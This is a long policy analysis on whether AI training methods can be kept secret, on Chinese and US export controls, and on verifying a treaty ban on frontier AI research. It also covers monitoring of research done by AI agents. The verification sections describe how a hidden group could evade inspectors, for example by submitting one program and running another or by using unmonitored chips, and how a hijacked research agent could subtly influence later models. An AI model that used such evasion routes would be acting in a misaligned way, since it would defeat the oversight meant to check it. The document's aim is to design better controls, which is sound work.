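DeepSeek had already published this formula in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. Rivals therefore knew at least one workable algorithm, but had little evidence that it was worth using on a large scale until OpenAI's announcement provided it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published a reasoning model trained in a broadly similar way on the same day as R1, so a single leak is unlikely to explain both.

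OpenAI said soon afterwards that it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This may have helped DeepSeek, but it is unlikely to fully explain its results. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first being trained on worked examples.

OpenAI probably kept the method to itself for longer than 130 days. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which later press reports linked to o1. R1 arrived about 14 months after the Reuters report. A company that releases nothing can keep a method secret for longer, because rivals do not see the results and have less reason to look for what produced them.

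### What the four-month lag measures

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which is close to the gap between o1 and R1. The estimate compares the capabilities of finished models, which depend on compute and distillation as well as on methods, so it doesn't show how long a method stays secret.

Compute probably makes the lag longer. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as of October 2026. The largest runs anywhere have probably passed 10²⁶, at least five times as much. Suppose that every method leaked on the day of its discovery. A developer with a fifth of the compute would still have to wait until better methods made up the difference:

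lag from compute alone = log(5) ÷ log(yearly rate of algorithmic progress)

That comes to about 18 months at 3× a year, 7 months at 16× and nearly 5 months at 60×. All three are longer than the lag Epoch AI found, so something must be helping open-weight developers catch up. Distillation is one likely explanation, since a closed model can supply training examples as soon as customers have access to it. Another is that open-weight developers have good methods of their own. Anthropic's McCandlish also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the true gap in compute may be smaller.

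A four-month lag could therefore arise if every method leaked immediately, or if none leaked and rivals found their own. To measure the effect of secrecy alone, researchers would have to track particular methods from discovery at one company to first use at another, but the companies do not publish those dates.

Even so, the figure helps show how much secrecy could achieve. If each new method reached a hidden group four months late, a compute limit would hold four months longer. At a rate of 3× a year, the owner of 16 H100s in the earlier example would wait 6.0 years instead of 5.7. A rival company could make up for a four-month delay in methods by using 1.4 times as much compute at 3× a year, or 2.5 times as much at 16×. Secrecy would have to delay methods by years to change the prospects for a long halt, but a few months could matter to a government that mainly wants to stay ahead.

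### China's draft export catalogue

China has proposed an export rule that explicitly covers unpublished training methods. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to the country's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The catalogue already includes some algorithms, which Beijing added in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its US business was sold to an American company, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

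Of the new entries, 23 concern AI. The draft would ban exports of six of these technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The bans mostly concern sensitive uses and data, such as AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure. Exporting training methods would require a licence under an entry on the "core technology" of large models. That entry covers the weights, important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture design, and techniques for optimising training and speeding up inference.

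A model's core technology needs a licence if the model passes any one of three thresholds. The table uses ChinaTalk's analysis of the draft.

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | No released model | Chinese developers are short of compute and can make strong models below it |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four released since mid-2024, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Developers choose the number of parameters and could stay just below |
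| "Global leading" capability, defined as a place in the world's top ten | Unclear | Rankings disagree, and the draft names no ranking body |

The parameter threshold makes sense for a country with few advanced chips. Many Chinese developers use mixture of experts, which lets a model be very large without using much training compute. The threshold will probably cover more models over time. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

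The top-ten threshold is the broadest, because a model can qualify through its overall performance, skill in one field, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it. Training efficiency matters most for algorithmic progress. A method that let a company train a fairly small model with unusually little compute might bring its core technology under the rule, even if the model passed neither numerical threshold.

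Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to check whether they are supplying any part of the core technology, even if they never hand over a complete model. A Chinese developer that taught a foreign partner its training recipe could therefore need a licence. But the same recipe would need no licence under this entry if the developer had used it only in models below the thresholds. The rule is easier to apply than a list of dangerous research subjects, since officials can start from a known model. It would miss most methods while researchers are still testing them on small models.

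Some other entries in China's draft export controls cover methods regardless of the model. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists techniques for connecting clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, scheduling their communication and keeping them running when parts fail, if the techniques meet certain performance levels. It makes sense to keep these methods secret, because few organisations have enough chips to develop them independently. The draft also restricts some designs for AI chips and memory chips.

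The AI entries exclude anything already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. For technology that isn't yet public, the ministry plans "automatic" licences in some cases, including open-source release and joint research that uses foreign resources. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that such exports could go ahead once the company has registered them. ChinaTalk notes that the public-domain exclusion gives companies a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final.

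The draft therefore gives the government more control over private sales of a method than over its publication. This fits a policy of protecting Chinese companies' commercial advantage while keeping the foreign users and goodwill that open models have brought them. The draft would do little to stop a hidden group from learning a method that a Chinese company chose to publish.

Distillation would also remain possible, because a foreign rival could collect a restricted model's answers online and train on them. The ministry says that letting foreign customers use such a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it questions, does not count as exporting its technology. Installing the model on infrastructure abroad would count, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), though a company that used its own overseas cloud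 could get an automatic licence.

### The registration duty in force since October

One part of Announcement 48 took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the 40 listed technologies. Exports already under way must be registered too. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, authorises its use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Registration gives officials information about which companies are sharing which technologies, but it does not mean that a company needs a licence.

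The rule on foreign owners follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the Chinese authorities reviewed the deal on security grounds and had it reversed. ChinaTalk expects that a similar purchase would need an export licence under the new rules, even if the company moved abroad first.

Registration has been quick in at least two cases. A social media account of China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media have an interest in presenting the system as easy, but the report suggests that leading companies think open-source release requires registration. None of the named cases involves an engineer leaving for a foreign employer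 with only what they remember.

The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the catalogue does not appear to have been finalised by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, says the ministries have yet to settle its scope, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, still calls it a proposal. Law firms sometimes post articles weeks after writing them, so both may have been out of date when they were posted.

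In the meantime, China completed a separate control on know-how. On 30 November the commerce ministry and the customs administration announced that exports of certain legged robots and related technology, including techniques for controlling their movement, would need licences from 29 December. IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which exempts movement-control technology used for basic research. A rule on AI training methods would be harder to limit in this way, because basic research on a small model can produce the same method that a company later uses in a large one.

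### American controls and deemed exports

US export rules for AI have so far focused on chips and finished models. The January 2025 rule on model weights created a control category, 4E091, for closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. It controlled the weights, so it would not have required an engineer to get a licence before describing how the company had trained the model. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply.

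The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went further in one respect by also restricting who could use the models inside the United States. The Commerce Department sent it as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular products. Officials can issue these letters without first writing a general rule, and had already used them for Nvidia's chips. Mondaq (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

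The order depended on the idea of a deemed export. Under US law, a company exports controlled technology when it releases the technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States. Showing someone a document or explaining a technique aloud can count as a release. Regulators treat the release as an export to that person's home country, so the company needs a licence if it would need one to send the technology there. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents, or people with refugee status or asylum.

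The order to Anthropic covered every foreign person, whatever their country. When the company suspended both models for all users, its foreign employees lost access too, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls. The decision applied only to these two models, so officials could issue a similar letter for a later one.

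The effects also reached companies that had nothing to do with Anthropic's security. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government because its Canadian teams had lost access to the models. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship.

The Chinese draft and the June order cover almost opposite activities.

| Activity | China's draft, for a model above a threshold | US order of June 2026, while in force |
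|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights to a foreign company | Licence | Licence |
| Teaching a foreign company the training method | Licence | Not mentioned in public accounts |
| Letting foreign customers use the model online | No licence | Licence |
| Letting a foreign employee use the model at home | Not addressed in the ministry's explanation | Licence |

The American approach blocks distillation by anyone who obeys the order but does not protect the method. The Chinese approach gives the method some protection but leaves distillation possible. A government that wanted to control both would have to combine the two approaches, which would interfere with ordinary customers as well as researchers.

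The Commerce Department could extend its deemed-export rules to training methods by adding them to its control list. An American laboratory would then need a licence before a researcher from a restricted country could attend a meeting about one of these methods, read its code or help to improve it. The exclusion for published research would not apply, because companies do not publish these methods. The definition of a controlled method would have to be narrow and clear, since staff would apply it in daily conversation without a lawyer present.

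### Foreign researchers

According to The Information, as cited by Homeland Security Newswire, officials had discussed a broader exclusion before the June letter. It would have barred foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, but officials dropped it from an executive order after companies objected. The security concern behind it is real, because some employees work with unreleased models, weights and source code, and testing what a model knows about biological weapons could reveal controlled information to the person running the test.

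Restricting access by nationality is a crude way to deal with that concern. It does not stop a citizen from selling a secret, and it excludes many people who would never do so. Leading laboratories also depend heavily on foreign researchers. If the rules force these researchers out, some will take what they know to a foreign competitor. For example, Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in the United States, lost his security clearance in 1950. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles.

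Homeland Security Newswire recommends a published framework for vetting foreign staff according to the risk of their work. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, gives the government a basis for this. It lists help with personnel vetting among the ways that security agencies may assist AI companies. Vetting would take time and would sometimes fail, but a company could limit it to the few dozen people who know its most valuable methods, including citizens. In the simple model above, which did not include nationality, reducing the number of people who know a secret had a large effect.

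### Slower research and less outside scrutiny

Secrecy slows research partly because laboratories repeat each other's mistakes. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described two approaches that had not worked well for the company: a model that scored each step of the reasoning and a search through possible answers. Other developers could then avoid them or try to find out what had gone wrong. A government that wants to halt AI development might welcome the delay caused by secrecy, but one that wants its own companies to lead would be slowing its universities and start-ups along with its rivals.

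Losing outside scrutiny is a problem for both kinds of government. If a company doesn't describe its training method, independent researchers cannot easily check whether the method encourages a model to deceive its users, or whether a safety technique works as claimed. They also cannot measure algorithmic progress well. More secrecy would widen the already large range of estimates, and regulators would be even less sure how long a compute limit would remain effective.

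Companies could report their methods confidentially to a regulator instead. This would restore some scrutiny without helping competitors, but it would also put every leading company's secrets in one archive, which foreign intelligence services would try hard to break into. The regulator could reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive methods at the company's offices and recording only how much compute they save, the figure it needs to revise a threshold.

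## Verifying that restricted research has stopped

A government that gives up some kind of AI research will want to know that its rivals have given it up too. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to a rule. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that it serves to detect cheating, to deter it, and to let countries that obey the rules show that they do. A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because inspectors can count chips but would have to establish that nobody is testing a forbidden idea on a server they don't know about.

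Even supporters of a ban consider it hard to verify that restricted research has stopped. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's draft agreement, Scher (2025) described verification as one of the plan's weak points and called his list of remedies "a kitchen sink approach". His 2026 paper organizes that list. It covers how governments could check compliance with a ban, but leaves open which research to ban.

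### Possible violators and the 28 mechanisms

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A secret state project would be good at security and might have hidden data centres, and inspectors might not know it exists. An established organisation, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek or Prime Intellect, is very good at AI development but generally obeys the law. Academics and other researchers with few resources might carry on out of conviction, but Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach to AI.

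He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups.

| Group | Number | Examples | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Secret state projects and independent researchers |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Known companies |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Anyone who needs a large monitored cluster |
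| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping existing methods and capable models from spreading | Anyone who would otherwise start with them |

Five of the 28, including the whole last group, are not verification in the usual sense. They make violations less likely without revealing any.

### The number of people to watch

Monitoring individual researchers is practical only if there are few to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers. This figure is a compromise between very different counts, and they explain how they reached several of them.

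| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 names credited on six models, plus an allowance for companies that publish no such list |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 896,000 staff at ten companies, most of them not researchers |
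| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Figures such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face |

These numbers are rough. In his talk, three months before the draft agreement came out, Scher estimated that top AI companies had only 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff.

The number of people inspectors need to track depends on what they want to prevent. A list of company staff might cover most of the people who can build a frontier model, but it could miss outsiders who find a useful training method, such as the contestants who developed Muon.

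Most researchers would probably stop once their work became a crime. Scher expects a ban to cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. If he is right, a compute limit could remain effective for much longer. In the earlier example, methods that improved 3× a year let the owner of 16 H100s catch up with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 5.7 years. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, catching up would take 57 years. If it still produced a third of the progress, because researchers now duplicate much of each other's work, catching up would take 17 years. However, the people who carried on might well be in a secret state project with plenty of money and chips, and they could then achieve more than such a small group otherwise would.

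### Evidence from people

Under Article IX of MIRI's draft, each country would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working on subjects close to the restricted ones, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. The international Research Controls division could also arrange interviews with current and former researchers, monitor where they are employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The United States and China would conduct the interviews and supply the auditors.

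Scher and colleagues also cite a gentler precedent. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they had less reason to sell their skills. AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a ban might need similar help.

Scher lists whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects. An insider can provide names, documents and the location of the chips, and explain what the work is for. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body might collect nothing from a government that cheats, so member states would probably have to fund the rewards. Article X of the draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, forbids retaliation and overrides confidentiality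 contracts. It does not promise cash rewards, which some governments might see as paying people to betray their country.

The more people a project needs, the more likely someone is to report it. If each insider independently has a 2% chance of reporting the project within a year, the chance that at least one does is 99.8% for a project with 300 staff, 64% for one with 50, and 10% for one with 5. The 2% is invented, and it would be much lower for people whom a state had chosen for their loyalty and housed on a military base. Whistleblowing also can't expose someone who works alone.

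Intelligence agencies can search for restricted research from the outside by intercepting messages, recruiting informants, and tracing payments for chips or staff. They can also read published scientific papers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. These methods usually produce clues, such as an unexplained chip rental, rather than proof. Scher and colleagues think determined agencies would notice a large project with many researchers and AI chips. Agencies might not notice a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers.

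Inspectors can test such clues through interviews. They could ask a former AI researcher about their present job and compare the answer with employment records and colleagues' accounts. If two inspectors spent half a day on each interview and interviewed everyone twice a year, covering 5,000 people would take about 45 inspectors, and covering 70,000 would take about 640. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit.

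Under Article IX, the researcher's own government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors. But few people would admit to working on a secret government project in front of an official from that government. Interviews are therefore least reliable for detecting secret state projects, and inspectors cannot interview people they have not identified. Lie detectors would help little. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

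### Inspection inside known companies

Inspectors have a much easier task at a company that has declared itself and agreed to let them in. Scher favours automated code review, in which an AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what inspectors need to know, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm. Code is fairly direct evidence, because researchers have to write a training method as code before they can test it. The review would miss secret projects, independent researchers, and company staff who work on equipment it does not cover.

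Many companies already use automated tools to look for bugs and security flaws in their code, but to enforce a treaty, inspectors must also be sure that the tools have checked all the code, cannot be tricked, and can recognise a forbidden method. FlashAttention, for instance, might look like routine work to make a program run faster. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives automated auditors its lowest grade for technological readiness, but sees no technical obstacle to espionage, whistleblower channels or tracking key researchers. The grades do not measure how many violations these methods would find or whether governments would accept them.

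A signed ledger would make it harder for a company to change its code after the fact. The company would regularly record a cryptographic fingerprint of its code, a short string that changes if anyone edits the code. It would not have to hand over the code until inspectors asked for a program, and they could then check that the program matched the fingerprint. The ledger would not help with code that the company never recorded.

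People could do the reviewing until the software is ready. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI, called whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The article argues that a slowdown needs no new technology, because most AI companies already log this information.

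The case for whole-lab inspection is convincing for work done on a company's own systems, but less so for an engineer who tests an idea at home on a rented server. Inspection also does not cover an undeclared state laboratory. AI Frontiers proposes finding one by comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips each country has declared, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This could reveal a large data centre, but probably not a few servers.

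Some cheaper checks mainly prevent honest mistakes. If companies register their research plans in advance, inspectors can warn them before they break a rule. A company that still breaks one has either relied on a wrong decision by the inspectors or avoided registration, so it has fewer excuses. Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly certify that no restricted research is under way. US law already makes chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher expects the research certificates to be useless against a highly competent adversary.

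### A secret method at a monitored cluster

Suppose a small group has 16 H100s that inspectors have never found, and uses them to develop a training method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of this size. If nobody in the group talks, inspectors will probably not learn of the discovery.

The group now wants to train a strong model. With the new method, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP with known methods. The run would take about five years on the group's own chips. About 320 H100s in a monitored data centre could finish it in 90 days, and inspectors who looked only at the size of the run would find nothing wrong.

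Scher therefore proposes that inspectors also check the method. Cluster users would submit all their training code. A program would compare it with known methods, and a specialist could then examine anything new to decide whether it matters for frontier AI. Scher and colleagues suggest allowing only methods on an approved list. Inspectors only have to recognise that a method is new, so they do not need to find out who discovered it or where.

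The group might submit one program and run another. To rule this out, inspectors can require a record of the run that includes the data, the settings and copies of the model's weights saved at regular intervals. They choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and see whether the weights match. If a share f of the intervals is false and inspectors repeat k of them:

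chance of finding at least one false interval = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the group used its method throughout, the first repeat would expose it. If it used the method in only a tenth of the intervals, 30 repeats would expose it 96% of the time. Hardware introduces small random differences even when everyone is honest, and Harack and colleagues call for urgent work to make training repeatable enough for such comparisons.

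This check is stronger than a search for a hidden group because inspectors know where to look and can demand cooperation. Under Article VII of the draft, a cluster's chips must be switched off if inspectors cannot assure themselves that the chips are doing only permitted work, so missing evidence is enough to stop a training run. Inspectors searching for a hidden group cannot act on missing evidence in this way, because they cannot tell a well-hidden group from one that does not exist.

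However, the tenfold saving also applies to the group's own chips. A model that used to take 10²⁴ FLOP now takes 10²³, which 16 H100s can complete in about six months without being inspected. A government with a large secret data centre could avoid monitored clusters, and Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem. Better training data might also get past the check. Methods for proving which data a developer used need more research, and an agreement would still have to specify which improvements in data are forbidden.

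Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Human inspectors could review training code sooner, but a company would have to show them much more of its work. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### Nuclear and chemical inspection

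Nuclear inspectors look for things that are hard to hide or move. The IAEA watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has put over 23,000 seals on equipment and containers of material. Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors waited outside former missile factories and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chemical weapons inspectors can compare a plant's records with its stocks and test samples for banned substances.

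Inspectors can't weigh a training method or detect its residue, as they can with nuclear material. Researchers keep notes, code and experiment logs because research is difficult without them, but they can delete or encrypt these records in minutes. AI chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material, so the verification methods that most resemble arms control are those that check what chips are doing.

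Surprise inspections would be less effective for algorithmic research than for compute. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, although no country has used this power. MIRI's draft includes similar inspections but requires the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Once the council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, which would make it hard to remove a large cluster but would not stop anyone from erasing a hard drive.

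Biological weapons may be a closer comparison, since a small laboratory can do dangerous work that looks much like ordinary medicine. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Western governments did not understand its scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. His defection supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers, but the programme shows that thousands of people can keep a secret for well over a decade.

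No arms treaty has perfect verification, as George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, acknowledged when he defended the missile treaty in 1988. He argued that its layers of checks were good enough. A research ban has less room for error. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of nuclear weapons, but one hidden training method could spread to every other hidden group and weaken the compute limit everywhere.

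### Objections to the monitoring

The monitoring could become a system for watching scientists. An earlier version of Article IX, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, proposed tracking researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs. Scher and colleagues dropped the tracking of movements and had the home government oversee interviews. Automated tools could also make the monitoring less intrusive by showing a human only the suspicious cases. But Article IX sets no date when monitoring ends for someone who once worked on a restricted subject, and it does not require a court's approval. The objection stands unless a drafter adds both.

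Inspectors might also carry trade secrets home. Under the draft, they may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, and its drafters point out that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. But Article X requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, so a company in a third country would have good reason to worry. Harack and colleagues warn that checks on personnel face a "much more severe" conflict between transparency and security than checks on hardware.

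AI Frontiers replies that inspection would reveal little new, because states can already steal most of what AI companies know. Companies do leak secrets, but nobody has measured how much or how fast. Inspecting whole labs would also give each side many of the other's unpublished methods, which both could use if the agreement collapsed. Automated review that reports only violations would largely solve this problem, but nobody has yet built a system that two rival governments would trust.

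Political misuse is harder to prevent. Scher acknowledges that governments could use some of these mechanisms to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. He sees little danger in whistleblower channels and much more in intrusive tools. For searches, he suggests warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Such warrants could restrain foreign inspectors and might stop a government from shielding its laboratories. They would not protect a dissident scientist whose own government accuses them of restricted research, because Article IX leaves the penalties to each country.

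Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence built by a private company might give perhaps one to ten people control over the most powerful technology in history. That may be a reason to accept the danger, but it does not protect anyone from it, so the objection remains largely unanswered, at least for countries without independent courts.

False accusations would be common even if everyone acted honestly. Suppose an automated reviewer screens 10,000 projects, of which 10 break the rules. If it catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other projects, it will report 9 guilty projects and about 200 innocent ones. Some of the innocent researchers may have found a restricted method by accident. An accused country also cannot easily prove that it has no secret project. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of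 suspected weapons programmes that inspectors later failed to find.

The draft gives an accused country five days to explain itself and lets the Executive Council ask for more evidence. These rules protect states better than individuals. Individuals face less danger if officials match the response to the strength of the evidence. An unfamiliar method at a monitored cluster is a good reason to stop a training run until its owner explains the method, which delays the owner's work. A prison sentence would require more evidence, because a court would also need to know whether the researcher meant to break the rule.

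## Regulating AI research done by AI systems

Whistleblowers, interviews and resident inspectors can reveal restricted research as long as people do most of it, but AI systems now do a growing share at the leading laboratories. Inspectors can't trace an AI system through employment records or count on it to report a violation. It does, however, need chips for every hour it works. Automation therefore makes research much harder to control by monitoring people, but easier to control by restricting chips.

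### Researchers that run on chips

An AI system does research as an agent, a model connected to tools that let it work through many steps on its own. It reads papers and code, writes a program, runs an experiment, looks at the result and tries again. Scher points out that most AI research today needs both human experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems are good enough at the work. A government that controls chips could then limit the number of AI researchers as well as the size of their experiments. A laboratory that loses most of its chips today can make up part of the loss by hiring people, but extra AI researchers would need chips too.

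Anyone who wants automated research also needs a capable model. Several of Scher's mechanisms rely on this.

| Control | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor what agents read and write | Software checks the text for signs of restricted research | Users can disguise the work, and the check covers only monitored chips |
| Let chips run only approved models | Each chip proves which model it is running | Similar locks on films and software have a poor record |
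| Prevent the training of models that can do AI research | Code makes up at most 5% of the training data, for example, and the model must score low on tests of AI research | Nobody can yet establish the most that a model is able to do |
| Keep capable models from spreading | Better security and limits on releasing weights | Company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state |

The 5% limit would probably make models worse at ordinary programming, which many customers pay for. It would also come too late for the models that developers already use in their research. Monitoring agents is more practical for now, because many AI companies already check their users' requests for prohibited purposes. Scher expects companies to have little trouble adding AI research to their prohibited uses. Proving to foreign inspectors that the check covers every chip would be much harder.

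### Copies on a hidden cluster

Copying an AI researcher costs almost nothing. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored have about 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, enough for one open-weight model of about a terabyte. One copy of the weights can serve many agents at once. If it served 50 agents working day and night, they would put in as many hours as 210 people working 40-hour weeks. Fifty is a guess, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a good researcher's.

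The agents also make a secret project harder to expose. In the earlier whistleblower example, a project with five staff had a 10% chance of exposure within a year. Hiring 210 more people would raise the chance to about 99%, but adding 50 agents would leave it at 10%.

Such a group would still be short of chips. The model fills most of their memory, so the group would have to stop its agents to run a sizeable experiment, or use a smaller and probably less capable model. Scher warns that smaller models able to do this research may eventually run on consumer hardware, where officials would be unlikely to find them.

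Automating AI research could shorten the time a compute limit stays effective, even if nobody hides anything. If automation doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a rate of 3× a year would become 9×, because two years of gains would arrive in one. The owner of 16 H100s in the earlier example would then match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP after 2.8 years instead of 5.7.

Controls on model access would also become much less effective once someone released the weights of a model that can do research on its own. Open-weight models lag by about four months overall, and may lag further in AI research because laboratories use some of their strongest models only internally. Even so, a government relying on these controls would have to act before such a model is released, possibly with little warning.

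### Monitoring agents instead of people

Scher notes that intensive monitoring raises fewer moral and legal objections when applied to AI systems than to human researchers. An inspector could record everything an agent reads and writes, repeat its work from the same starting point, or give it a false assignment to see whether it breaks the rules. Most democracies would not tolerate doing this to a scientist all day. Suspending an agent while officials examine its work also deprives no one of liberty.

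Monitoring AI research agents could expose information that people want to keep private. The agents' instructions may contain trade secrets, and the chips that run them can also run chatbots, so checking all inference would expose private conversations. A regulator could avoid much of this exposure by monitoring only agents that can change a frontier developer's training code or start experiments on its clusters.

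Companies have their own reasons to keep such records. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, warn that research agents inside a laboratory have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took over one could subtly influence the development of later systems. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes a plan that Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", under which the company would record critical development activity and use AI to look for threats from its staff and its AI systems. Inspectors could use the same records if they could check that the company had left nothing out.

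### How much of the research is automated

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean anything from a small amount of AI assistance to a process that involves no people. According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some AI companies count any AI feedback that improves a model, while others count only fully autonomous improvement. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) distinguish automated AI research and development (R&D), which includes any use of AI to speed up the work, from fully automated AI R&D, in which AI systems run the entire process.

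In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise it. Anthropic said its own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Both announcements describe how much of a task AI can do after a person has set it. In October, Sarma and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

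Neither measure shows how much faster the research goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up the research much if the remaining three-quarters delayed the whole project. In Anthropic's measurements of staff productivity, employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

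That figure comes from informal polls and interviews conducted by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In May, METR (2026) itself criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and added that people find it hard to judge AI's effect on their own work. A regulator should give self-reported productivity little weight.

### The evidence on acceleration

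METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that since October 2025, the company's models had improved on a combined index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Human researchers remained in control and mainly used the models as assistants.

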